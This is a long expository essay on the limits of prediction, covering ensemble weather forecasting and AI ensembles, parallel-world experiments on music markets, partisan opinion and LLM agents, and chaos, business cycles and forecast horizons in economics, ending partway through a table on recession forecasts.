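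Forecasters usually report the score relative to climatology. If, judging by past years, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24°C are equally likely, climatology scores 2.2 here, and the ensemble's skill is 1 − 1.28/2.2, or 0.42. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one only as good as climatology.

### Why the spread changes from day to day and where it stops

Errors grow at different rates in different weather. An uncertainty that doubles every day grows 64-fold in six days, while one that doubles every three days grows only fourfold. *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*, by Buizza and Richardson, describes a July forecast in which ECMWF grouped the ensemble members into three scenarios for Europe. All three had nearly the same low-pressure pattern over the south-east, so the wind forecast for Istanbul had little spread even several days ahead.

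To test whether differences in spread correspond to differences in error, forecasters group forecasts by spread and calculate each group's average error. Haiden and colleagues found that the spread was only a moderately good guide to the error one day ahead, but that by day six most global ensembles captured the variations in error well. In *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, Haiden (2026) reports that for temperatures near the ground at day five, the spread is useful for predicting daily changes in error averaged over a large area, which is a weaker claim than that it can predict the error of a forecast for one town.

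The spread stops growing when the ensemble members share only the season and the place. Each member still contains realistic storms, but in different positions, as if it had been picked at random from past years. The members then have the climatological variance, σ², and their mean is the climatological average, so the spread and the error of the mean both level off at σ.

A single forecast does worse than that. The difference between two unrelated weather states has a variance of 2σ², so the error levels off at √2 σ. This is the 41% above the error of a climatological average that ECMWF (2015) gives in its user guide. Before it gets there, the single forecast passes a point at which climatology would have been the better bet. If the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal is r, and both vary by the same amount, the mean squared error is

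2σ²(1 − r).

This equals σ² when r is 0.5. The forecast still contains information at that point, because halving its departures from normal would reduce its mean squared error to 0.75σ². Averaging an ensemble has much the same effect, because features on which the members disagree cancel out.

Climatology also only approximates where an ensemble ends up, because slow parts of the climate, such as the tropical Pacific, can shift the odds for months. On 1 May 2024, ECMWF's seasonal ensemble predicted 23 Atlantic tropical storms, give or take four, compared with a normal count of about 13, and 18 formed. It also predicted that a measure of the season's total storm energy would be about 100% above average, but it was about 20% above. The ensemble correctly predicted an active season but was very overconfident about how active it would be.

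### How far ahead forecasts beat climatology

Zhang and colleagues' limit of about ten days applies to single forecasts of the broad pressure pattern. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (2015), Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher measured how long an ensemble stays better than climatology on the CRPS. It stayed better for 16 to 23 days when predicting values at one place and one moment, and for longer when predicting averages over wider areas or longer periods.

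| Forecast | Standard | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, 500-millibar height | Correlation of 0.6 | About 10 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Single forecast, daily rainfall | Rainfall score (SEEPS) of 45% | 3–4 days | Haiden and colleagues |
| Ensemble, daily rainfall | CRPS 10% better than climatology | About 7 days | Haiden and colleagues |
| Ensemble, value at one place and moment | CRPS any better than climatology | 16–23 days | *The Forecast Skill Horizon* |
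| Ensemble, extreme warmth near the ground | Any skill | Up to week 5 | Haiden |

The rows use different standards, so the difference between ten days and 23 doesn't measure the gain from using an ensemble. ECMWF chose the two rainfall thresholds so that the scores would track skill at those lead times, and some skill remains beyond them. The 16 to 23 days also don't refute a two-week limit on useful forecasts of daily weather, because even a slight advantage over climatology counts as skill. In the warmth forecasts, skill drops most between week 2 and the period half a week later, roughly when we would expect it to if that limit holds.

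Forecasts have improved steadily. The typical error in five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometres up (the 850-millibar level) has fallen by 40% since 1985. Over the last 20 years, the share of ensemble forecasts with large errors in temperature near the ground has fallen from about 7% to 3%. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the November 2024 upgrade brought the largest gain in the ensemble's upper-air scores of any upgrade since 2011. At longer ranges, ECMWF's advisory committee saw some improvement in week 2, but no statistically robust increase in skill at predicting warm summer and cold winter spells in weeks 3 and 4.

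### AI ensembles

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a weather state that could plausibly follow the two before it. Starting from different noise produces a different ensemble member. Price and colleagues reported in *Nature* that GenCast scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The comparison used weather from 2019, when ECMWF's ensemble still had an 18-kilometre grid. ECMWF has since moved to a nine-kilometre grid and made a large upgrade in 2024, so the figure does not describe the present gap.

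ECMWF put its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025. It has 51 members and a grid of about 31 kilometres. Its designers add random noise inside the network at each step and train it on the CRPS, using two members at a time. One part of the score rewards both members for being close to the weather that followed, and the other rewards distance between them, which stops them from collapsing into one smooth average. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that this method needs much less computation than the kind of refinement GenCast uses and gave more accurate forecasts in tests.

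They report improvements over the physics-based ensemble of up to 25% for conditions above the ground. Error reductions of 5–15% are more typical, and rainfall forecasts gain half a day to a day of lead time. In the latest comparison by Haiden, the CRPS was up to 15% lower for temperature near the ground and up to 10% lower at the 850-millibar level. Large winter temperature errors outside the tropics were usually 10–20% less frequent, and occasionally 50%.

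When AIFS ENS launched, the physics-based ensemble forecast wind near the ground better, and it still has the finer grid. In April 2025 a storm dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and AIFS ENS underpredicted it more. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* also notes that the spread of AIFS ENS at the 850-millibar level is too large between days two and eight. This is probably because AIFS ENS starts from the same perturbations as the physics-based ensemble, although its errors are smaller.

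AI forecasts also depend on the kind of starting data they were trained on. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF changed its assimilation system in 2026, the older AIFS models' errors in temperature near the ground grew by up to 20%. Further training on the new data removed nearly all of the increase.

### What the spread is evidence of

The growth of the spread shows that in the model, differences no larger than today's uncertainty eventually determine the weather. The match between spread and error over thousands of forecasts is good evidence that this is true of the atmosphere too, though it is not fully independent evidence, because forecasters tune the ensemble to produce that match. In its 2024 upgrade, for example, ECMWF made the singular-vector perturbations 15% smaller.

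An AI ensemble supports less of this argument. In AIFS ENS, even the control forecast, which starts from the unperturbed state, varies randomly as it runs. A good match between spread and error therefore shows that the network has learned how uncertain its forecasts should be, but it does not show how much of that uncertainty grew from small differences at the start.

Nor can the spread show which parts of the world mattered. The 50 members differ everywhere at once, over the Pacific, the Sahara and the Alps, and a wide range of outcomes in Paris could come from any of these differences. Ensemble sensitivity analysis tries to separate them. The forecaster picks an outcome J, such as tomorrow's pressure over Seattle, and a feature x of the starting state, such as the present pressure at a point offshore. The sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted through the members:

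slope = cov(J, x) / var(x).

If members that start with a pressure 1 millibar lower offshore end up 0.8 millibars lower over Seattle on average, the slope is 0.8.

Ryan Torn and Gregory Hakim (2008), in *Ensemble-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied this method to 24-hour forecasts for western Washington State. The average pressure there was most sensitive to conditions just to the west, over the Pacific. To test the method, they withheld the pressure reading of a single buoy in the sensitive area in 30 cases, reran the forecast, and compared the change with what the ensemble had predicted. The two agreed very well, though less so as they considered more observations together. Even so, about a hundred of the most important observations were enough to estimate how much several thousand would reduce the forecast's uncertainty.

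This comes closer to showing what an outcome depends on, but a slope across members is still a correlation. Suppose the pressure at point A has no effect on Seattle but always rises and falls with the pressure at neighbouring point B, which has a strong effect. The slope for A will be as large as the slope for B. An adjoint model would give A a sensitivity of zero, since changing A alone would not change the forecast for Seattle. Ancell and Hakim (2007) compared the two methods on a winter forecast for the same region, using 90 members, and got very different maps. The adjoint map showed small, strongly tilted structures low in the atmosphere, whereas the ensemble map showed whole weather systems.

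The maps differ because an adjoint measures counterfactual dependence, while the ensemble slope measures usable information. A reading at A improves the forecast for Seattle because it indicates the pressure at B. If the correlation between a feature and the outcome is 0.6, measuring the feature perfectly removes 36% of the forecast's variance and reduces its spread by 20%.

Chance correlations limit which influences the method can detect. With 90 members, about one unrelated point in 20 will show a correlation stronger than 0.21 by chance, so a map of 10,000 points could contain 500 false signals. Torn and Hakim used statistical tests to screen these out, but such tests also discard real influences that are weak. If an outcome ten days away depended equally on 100 independent features around the globe, each would have a correlation of only 0.1 with it, and distinguishing that from zero would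 take about 400 members. AI models could supply them with little computation, since AIFS ENS can generate any number of members. But the resulting sensitivity map would depend on how the network responds to small changes in the initial conditions, and this response is where these models are least like the atmosphere.

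## A music market run in parallel copies

A weather service can run its model 50 times from slightly different states, but nobody can rerun the history of a country or a hit record. The nearest substitute is to put similar people into separate groups, start each group the same way, and compare the results. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with a website called Music Lab. They wanted to know why hit songs sell so much better than average ones when even experts can't pick the hits in advance.

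### Eight copies of one market

The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. Two experts in popular music recognised none of the bands. Participants saw a menu of bands and titles, clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free.

The experiment ran twice, with different people each time. Both times, the website randomly assigned participants to nine groups. About 1,400 people in the independent condition saw only the bands and titles. The other eight groups, called worlds, had about 700 people each, who also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, and participants did not know about the other worlds. In the first experiment, which lasted 69 days, the songs appeared in a grid, in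 a different random order for each person. In the second, which lasted 83 days, each world listed its songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

A song's market share, m, is its fraction of all the downloads in its world. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which for S songs is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 when one song takes everything. Four songs with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have a Gini coefficient of 0.45. A song's unpredictability is the difference in its share between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds, and the overall measure is the average over all 48 songs. A song that took 10%, 4% and 1% of the downloads in three worlds would have differences of 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, or 6 on average.

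Worlds would differ a little even if nobody imitated anyone. Each world in the first experiment recorded about 800 downloads. If those downloads were spread among 48 equally popular songs, chance alone would make a song's share differ by about 0.6 percentage points between two worlds. To account for this, the researchers randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and used the average difference between the halves as a baseline.

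In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the worlds differed from one another by more than the baseline. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in market share and the middling ones in rank. Eight worlds, like an eight-member weather ensemble, are too few to show the rarer outcomes.

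Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not eliminate this unpredictability. Their conclusion is convincing for information a market researcher could learn, such as the average tastes of the audience. But they did not show that the outcome would be unpredictable to someone who knew exactly who would arrive, in what order, and how each person would respond to the counts.

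### Whether good songs recover

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) used an experiment with 12,207 participants to test how long false popularity lasts. In two worlds, they let the download counts build up and then reversed the ranking. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later visitors saw the false counts, and the website added new downloads to them as usual.

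At first, the false ranking led people to download the weaker songs more than their quality warranted. The swap favoured the weaker song in 20 of the 24 pairs, but van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, found that its advantage then shrank in all 20. Among the second half of the visitors, the song that had fallen from first place to last beat its rival by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before all the better songs had caught up.

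An early lead can last only if enough later people follow it. Van de Rijt gives the example of an option that 15% of people would choose without knowing what others chose. By luck, 95% of the first group choose it. If the second group is the same size and gives equal weight to taste and popularity, 55% of them choose it, halfway between 15% and 95%. The option's overall share falls to 75%, so only 45% of the third group choose it, and the lead continues to shrink.

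The same reasoning gives a general rule for how fast a lead shrinks or grows. Let q be the share an option would get without imitation and s its share of the first n choices. Suppose the next person chooses it with probability q + w(s − q), where w is the weight that people give to popularity. One more choice moves the share by about 1/n of the difference between that choice and s. On average, the gap s − q therefore changes by (w − 1)(s − q)/n, and over many choices

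gap ∝ n^(w − 1).

If w is ½, the gap halves each time the number of choosers quadruples. If w is 0.9, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many choosers. If w is 1, the effect of early luck lasts indefinitely, and if w is greater than 1, the gap grows up to some limit. So even a market that would eventually correct itself can keep an undeserved hit at the top for as long as the song is on sale.

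Van de Rijt also reanalysed the original Music Lab data, splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The correlation between the songs' popularity and quality rankings was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment it rose from about 0.63 to 0.77 on average, almost as high as the 0.79 in comparable samples from the independent group. In the second it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 in the independent samples. He describes the correction as close to complete, which fits the first experiment better than the second.

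Salganik and colleagues, however, had found that inequality and unpredictability stayed relatively stable as more people took part, and they doubted that a larger experiment would have given different results. Both findings can be true because a rank correlation counts all 48 songs equally, whereas the unpredictability measure depends heavily on the few songs with large shares. The songs can finish in roughly the same order in two worlds even if the top song is a bigger hit in one than in the other.

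To test whether people's choices eventually overcome a false lead, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment in which people chose between pairs of pictures, song fragments or short texts. He gave the less-liked option in each of seven pairs a false lead, and in every trial the better-liked option ended up dominant. He expects early leads to last longer in real markets where unpopular options are hidden or popularity makes an option more useful. For example, shops may stock only bestsellers, and people may need the same software as their colleagues. The experiment included neither effect.

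### Political issues that changed sides

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues used parallel groups to test whether chance could also decide which political party supports an issue. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar topics, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten groups, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats who had already answered were more likely than Republicans to agree with it, in red if Republicans were more likely, and in purple if the parties were level. The other two groups got no information about earlier answers.

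The colours made the parties disagree more. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement averaged 21 to 29 percentage points in the eight groups, depending on how strongly people identified with their party, and about 10 in the other two. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree differed between groups. For example, Democrats supported a statement about students' character in one group, while Republicans supported it in four others. For any two of the eight groups, there was a 49% chance that opposite parties supported a given statement, about the same as a coin toss.

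The party difference among the first ten people in a group predicted the difference among everyone who followed well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was lower in the groups without colours. Macy and colleagues give it as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another, apparently because 0.18 is the square of the correct figure.

A party's lead on an issue soon became hard to reverse because the colour did not show the size of the lead, so a one-point lead produced the same colour as a 30-point lead. About 62% of answers in these groups matched the majority of earlier answers from the person's own party. In a simplified version of the experiment, suppose each new person has a 62% chance of answering in line with the current colour. A lead of one answer then has a 61% chance of eventually disappearing, while a lead of ten has less than a 1% chance.

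Macy and colleagues chose this display because the exact counts in Music Lab had let each dissenter weaken the signal a little. They argue that the colours are also more realistic, since people usually know which party supports a policy but not by how much. They found no sign that the groups became more alike between the first third of participants and the last.

The result also depended on how much people imitated one another. In a second version, 2,310 people competed for $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement before giving their own opinion. They paid less attention to earlier answers, and the groups without colours became a better predictor of the outcome (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people (0.42). Both versions used issues on which few people had firm views, so they provide little evidence about long-standing disputes such as abortion.

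### The same market with AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab design with language models instead of people. They ran 168,480 agents on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent was a copy of one model with an invented age, background and taste in music. It picked four of 48 titles, read their lyrics, and decided which songs to recommend. Every model had one independent world and 16 worlds in which agents saw earlier recommendations. Eight of the 16 showed the titles in random order and eight sorted them by popularity.

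Two halves of the same population gave nearly identical results without the counts, but the worlds diverged with them, in most models more than the human worlds had. Models that do not reason step by step before answering were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people, and three were slightly less so when the lists were sorted. Hashemi and colleagues also split each world's recommendations in half, as van de Rijt had done, and found no consistent movement back towards the independent ranking. In the sorted worlds, the average change was close to zero.

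More capable models followed the crowd less, and Hashemi and colleagues expect newer ones to follow it even less on tasks this simple. They also caution that the comparison with people is rough, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, had to assess exactly four songs, and interacted only with copies of the same model. When agents could assess up to 12 songs, the worlds differed less. No correction appeared over 720 agents, but one could still come later, because by the rule above a lead can take thousands of choices to fade.

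### How path dependence differs from chaos

Macy and colleagues attribute their results to "the sensitivity of opinion cascades to the initial conditions". This is loosely right, because groups that started alike ended far apart, but the process is better described as path dependence, in which early events have a lasting effect on which of several possible outcomes a process settles into. An undecided issue is like the pendulum balanced near the top of its circle. A slight push can send it either way, but makes little difference once it has started to fall.

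Growth by imitation also slows down in a way that chaotic growth does not. Suppose people respond so strongly to popularity that w is 1.5. The gap then doubles each time the number of choosers quadruples, so a gap that exists after 10 choosers doubles by the 40th, again by the 160th and again by the 640th. If people arrive at a steady rate, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. A Lyapunov exponent can't describe this, because the growth rate keeps falling as each new choice becomes a smaller part of the total.

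The differences between worlds levelled off in Music Lab, but this alone does not distinguish it from chaos, since the spread of a weather ensemble levels off too. The better test is whether the early state still helps to predict the later one. Today's weather map is almost useless for predicting where particular storms will be in a month. In the partisan experiment, the first ten answers predicted the later ones almost as well when Macy and colleagues left out the first 100 people (0.65 instead of 0.67). In Music Lab's second experiment, early downloads predicted a song's later success better than its quality did, though in the first experiment they did not. So a record company that can't pick hits in advance might still learn a good deal by releasing several songs and watching the first few weeks.

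The experiments also don show how small a cause can change the outcome. Laskar and Gastineau moved Mercury by less than a millimetre and left everything else the same. The Music Lab worlds had different visitors throughout, which makes them closer to an ensemble with random variations at every step than to one in which only the starting states differ. Nobody has rerun a world with the same people in the same order and a single download removed.

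These experiments also could not show a region of dependence that widens with time, because the researchers kept the groups apart. A Music Lab world's charts depended only on its own visitors, however long it ran. Those visitors came once, could not discuss the songs on the site, and saw no advertising or reviews. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets. Real markets also affect one another, as when a song that succeeds in one country reaches listeners in another. Such contact could make markets more alike, or it could spread the effects of chance events in one market to all the others.

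## The growth and recessions of national economies

Economists cannot rerun a country's economy to see whether a recession would happen again. They have only one history of each economy, so they search that record for signs of sensitivity to initial conditions, or build models and compare them with it. They disagree about what causes booms and recessions. The dominant view is that an economy left alone would settle into steady growth, but outside shocks keep disturbing it. The rival view is that the economy generates its own ups and downs, which would be irregular even without shocks if the process is chaotic.

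### Looking for chaos in economic data

A series of growth rates records only one variable, but the state of an economy has many. To reconstruct something like that state, economists treat each run of m successive growth rates as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. With m = 2, the growth rates 1, 3, 2, 0 give the points (1, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 0). If a deterministic system with few variables produced the series, and m is large enough, the points reproduce the system's dynamics.

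The correlation-dimension test measures how much of the space the points fill. Let C(ε) be the share of pairs of points that lie within a small distance ε of each other. Then

C(ε) ∝ ε^D,

where D is the dimension. For points along a curve, halving ε halves the share of close pairs, so D is 1. For points spread over a surface, it cuts the share to a quarter, so D is 2. The economist then repeats the calculation with larger values of m. Random numbers fill whatever space they are in, so D keeps rising with m, but for a deterministic system it levels off.

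The Brock-Dechert-Scheinkman (BDS) test asks only whether successive values are independent. Suppose two randomly chosen quarters have growth rates within ε of each other 30% of the time. If quarters are independent, two pairs of consecutive quarters should match in both positions 0.3², or 9%, of the time. In general, independence implies that

C(m, ε) = C(1, ε)^m.

If matches are clearly more common than this, the past contains some information about what follows, but not necessarily because of chaos. LeBaron (1994) notes in *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance* that the BDS test "is not a test for chaos". For example, the test can detect that stock prices go through calm and turbulent periods, which make the size of tomorrow's change partly predictable even if its direction is not.

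After almost ten years of such tests, LeBaron saw little or no evidence of chaos in any economic series, though many series were nonlinear. Business cycles, for instance, seem to behave differently in expansions and contractions. The main exception was William Barnett and Ping Chen's 1988 claim to have found chaos in measures of the US money supply, which other economists disputed.

Barnett and Serletis (1998), in *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos*, see some evidence of chaos in financial data. They cite a study of daily gold and silver prices that estimated a dimension between 6 and 7, which rose sharply when the data were shuffled. But they also cite the physicist David Ruelle's rule that N observations can reveal chaos only if its dimension is well below 2 log₁₀ N. The study had about 3,000 observations, which gives a limit of 7, so its estimate was about as high as the data allowed.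 Most macroeconomic series have between 100 and 800 values, which gives limits between 4 and 5.8. A later study of four stock-market indices used up to 97,185 observations, some only 15 seconds apart. It rejected independence for all four indices but found no low-dimensional chaos.

### Why the question remains open

Barnett also arranged a blind competition among the tests. He sent experts simulated series from five processes, each in a short version of 380 values and a long version of 2,000. A test that estimates the Lyapunov exponent directly was right about all ten series. The BDS test was right about all the long series but gave ambiguous results for three of the short ones. Some tests therefore work well on clean examples, but the only chaotic process in the competition was a simple equation with no noise, whereas shocks disturb a real economy at every step. Such noise makes high-dimensional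 chaos difficult, and perhaps impossible, to distinguish from randomness.

Financial series are longer and more accurate, but trading tends to remove the patterns that a test would need. To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, a researcher must forecast well over short periods and then measure how quickly the forecasts get worse. LeBaron calculated that someone who had known only whether the pound would rise or fall against the dollar each week between 1974 and 1992 could have earned about 1% a week, or 68% a year, and about 30% a year after paying 0.5% on every trade. Traders would compete away such an opportunity, so LeBaron doubts that any financial series is predictable enough to reveal chaos.

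Even a clear positive result would not show that the economy itself was chaotic. Weather affects harvests and the demand for heating, so data from a stable economy could show signs of chaos that came from the atmosphere. According to Barnett and Serletis, no published test could distinguish this from chaos arising within the economy, and they advise against a strong opinion either way.

An economy might also amplify small disturbances only at certain times, as the atmosphere does. LeBaron fitted simple equations to daily trading volume and price volatility on the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1988. Small disturbances shrank on days with high volume. On days with low volume and low volatility, a disturbance could nearly double by the next day (the square root of the 3.85 he reports). He does not regard this as chaos, because the system does not stay in the unstable region.

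### Models that produce their own fluctuations

Theorists have built models in which people's reactions to one another produce chaos or cycles. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who repeatedly play the same game and learn from the results. Each player has 50 possible moves. The payoffs for every combination of moves are random numbers, drawn once and then fixed. A player gives each move i a score Qᵢ and plays it with frequency

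xᵢ = e^(βQᵢ) / Σₖ e^(βQₖ),

so moves with higher scores become more common. The constant β determines how strongly a player favours them. After each round the score changes to

(1 − α)Qᵢ + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ yⱼ,

where Πᵢⱼ is the payoff from move i against the opponent's move j, and yⱼ is how often the opponent plays j. The constant α measures forgetting. If α is 0.01, a payoff loses half its influence after 69 rounds.

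When one player's gain was roughly the other's loss and both forgot quickly, their strategies usually settled down. When the payoffs were unrelated and both had long memories, the strategies usually kept changing, either in a repeating cycle or chaotically. In some chaotic runs, the probability of a move would fall as low as 10⁻⁷², and the move would later become very common. The players' combined winnings had quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much like returns in financial markets.

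No outside shocks enter this model, so the players produce all the irregularity. The model assumes that the game never changes and that each player responds to the opponent's average behaviour instead of to individual moves. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with estimates from experiments on people and concluded that real learning may take place near or within the chaotic range, although most of those experiments used games with few moves. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reports that complex dynamics become ubiquitous when many players learn this way. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even with two players and two moves each, but leaves open whether it occurs outside the model. These games show how competition could keep an economy from settling, but they are not models of recessions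 because they have no jobs, factories or output.

An earlier version of *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis* (Beaudry, Galizia and Portier, 2020) reports that hours worked, unemployment and the use of factory capacity tend to rise and fall over about nine to ten years. *Reviving the Limit Cycle View of Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2015), by the same economists, explains how people's spending decisions could cause such a pattern. When others are buying, unemployment is low and taking on debt seems less risky, so people prefer to buy at the same time. Their purchases bunch together, and booms alternate with slumps.

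In the model by Beaudry and colleagues, the economy follows a limit cycle, a loop to which it returns after a disturbance. Outside shocks make the loop irregular. These shocks can be very short-lived, whereas Beaudry and colleagues note that most other models need persistent shocks to explain the same data. Their conclusion depends on three choices. They include somewhat longer fluctuations than economists usually count as business cycles, they assume that financial frictions make people's spending decisions reinforce one another, and they allow the economy's resting point to be unstable. Many standard methods rule out an unstable resting point, so they could not have found a limit cycle even if one existed.

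Two economies at slightly different points on the same limit cycle stay about equally far apart, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero and the cycle is not chaotic. Shocks can still make its timing hard to predict. If each ten-year cycle runs early or late by about a year, independently of the others, the typical timing error grows with the square root of the number of cycles. It reaches two years after four cycles and five years, half the length of a cycle, after 25. In a chaotic system the error would grow exponentially.

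*Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model* (Asano and colleagues, 2019) modifies a standard growth model by dropping the assumption that households plan perfectly. Instead, each household occasionally copies the savings rate of whichever neighbour in its social network consumes the most. If households do this rarely enough, total output begins to rise and fall irregularly, and the population divides into rich households that save a lot and poor ones that save little. The fluctuations come from imitation, as in the music market, but here each choice also changes the wealth on which later choices depend. The model shows that a simple rule of behaviour is enough to produce irregular cycles, though not that real recessions arise this way.

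### Whether one firm can move a whole economy

Economists long had a reason to ignore events at individual firms, which was that good and bad luck should cancel out across a large economy. Suppose each firm's output varies independently by a typical amount σ, and firm i produces a share wᵢ of the total. Total output then varies by

σ √(Σᵢ wᵢ²).

If all N firms are the same size, each share is 1/N and the expression becomes σ/√N. With a million firms and a σ of 10%, total output varies by only 0.01%.

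Gabaix (2011) objects in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* that firms differ greatly in size. Their sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the largest firm is about twice as big as the second and three times as big as the third. Total variation then falls only in proportion to 1/ln N, as the Oxford course notes *Lecture 5* explain. For a million firms, 1/ln N is 0.072, compared with 0.001 for 1/√N, so with a σ of 10% the effect on total output is about 0.7% instead of 0.01%.

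The exact figure for these million firms is slightly higher. If the firm ranked i has a size proportional to 1/i, the sizes add up to about 14.4 times that of the largest firm, which therefore produces 6.9% of total output. The square root of the sum of squared shares is 0.089, so total output varies by 0.9%. The largest firm causes 61% of the variance, and the ten largest together cause 94%. Going from a million firms to a trillion would only about halve the variation, which falls roughly as 1/ln N, whereas it would reduce the variation a thousandfold if all firms were the same size.

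Gabaix found that events specific to the 100 largest American firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth. This estimate depends on separating those events from conditions that affect many firms at once, such as a change in interest rates. If the separation is imperfect, some of that third is due to conditions in the wider economy.

Trade between firms can also spread a shock. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) analysed how trouble in one sector reaches its customers and then their customers. The effect on total output depends on which sectors supply which. In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 equal-sized sectors, a fall in a supplier's output causes a percentage fall half as large in each sector that depends on it. If the sectors form a ring in which each supplies the next, a 10% fall in one causes falls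 of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on around the ring. Together, these falls equal 20% of one sector's output, or 0.02% of total output. But if the other 999 sectors all depend on the same supplier, a 10% fall there reduces total output by about 5%. With a million sectors, the loss would be a thousand times smaller in the ring but still about 5% with the common supplier.

Adding trading links does not by itself make the effect of a shock larger. If every sector in the example bought equally from all the others, the losses would again add up to about 20% and the effect on the total would be as small as in the ring. Acemoglu and colleagues show more generally that shocks to single sectors cause large fluctuations only if some sectors are much more important suppliers than others. A later paper, *The Network Origins of Large Economic Downturns* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi), shows that supply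 links can also make deep recessions much more likely, even if very large shocks to individual sectors are extremely rare.

Changes in the relative sizes of sectors may also explain why economies are less volatile in some decades than in others. In *The Great Diversification and Its Undoing*, Carvalho and Gabaix held the volatility of each sector constant and let only its share of sales change over time. The resulting measure had significant power to explain changes in the volatility of the whole economy.

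In both accounts, a shock to an important firm or supplier matters because it is large from the start or reaches many customers directly. Its effect does not keep growing exponentially, so neither account requires chaos. The smallest of the million firms produces less than a ten-millionth of total output, so in these models its closure never matters much. In a chaotic economy, even that closure could eventually decide whether there was a recession. The models imply that news about a few giant firms and central suppliers is far more useful to a forecaster than the same amount of news about the rest.

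### How far ahead forecasts beat the average

An economic forecast is informative if it is more accurate than predicting the variable's long-run average, much as a weather forecast has to beat climatology. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* points out that meteorologists do not normally publish forecasts beyond the horizon where they stop beating climatology, whereas economists have agreed little on where the equivalent horizon lies.

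In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) tested averages of many professional forecasts of quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. The forecasts covered the euro area and the G7 countries between 1996 and 2016. In the first test, they compared the forecasts' squared errors with those from always predicting average growth. In the second, they checked whether forecasts and outcomes were positively correlated. The median for how far ahead forecasts passed, across the eight economies, was 1.5 quarters in the first test and two in the second. Both tests gave two quarters for the United States and one for Japan and Canada. The results differed most for Italy, at one quarter in the first test and five in the second.

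Inflation forecasts appeared to be useful further ahead, for about three quarters, but mostly because inflation is usually defined as the change in prices over a whole year. A forecast for two quarters ahead therefore already includes one known quarter. According to the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), a three-quarter horizon for the yearly rate suggests that forecasters can predict the quarterly rate only for the current quarter. The same effect explains why earlier studies of yearly GDP growth found horizons of four to six quarters.

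These horizons could be too short, because the tests had at most 79 quarters to work with and could have missed a small amount of skill, and because a better method might have produced better forecasts from the same information. A language model that forecasts the recession of 2009 may have been trained on text about it, so a fair test of whether AI systems have such a method must use quarters that have not happened yet. That will take a long time, since each year adds only four quarters.

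### How many recessions forecasters saw coming

A good forecast would be most useful for recessions, but forecasters have a poor record of predicting them. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell, and checked how many the average private forecast and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had predicted at each stage.

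| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted by private forecasters | Recessions predicted by the IMF | Average private forecast of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 of 153 | 6 of 153 | 5.9 points too high |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 4.8 points too high |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 | 2.0 points too high |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 | 0.4 points too high |

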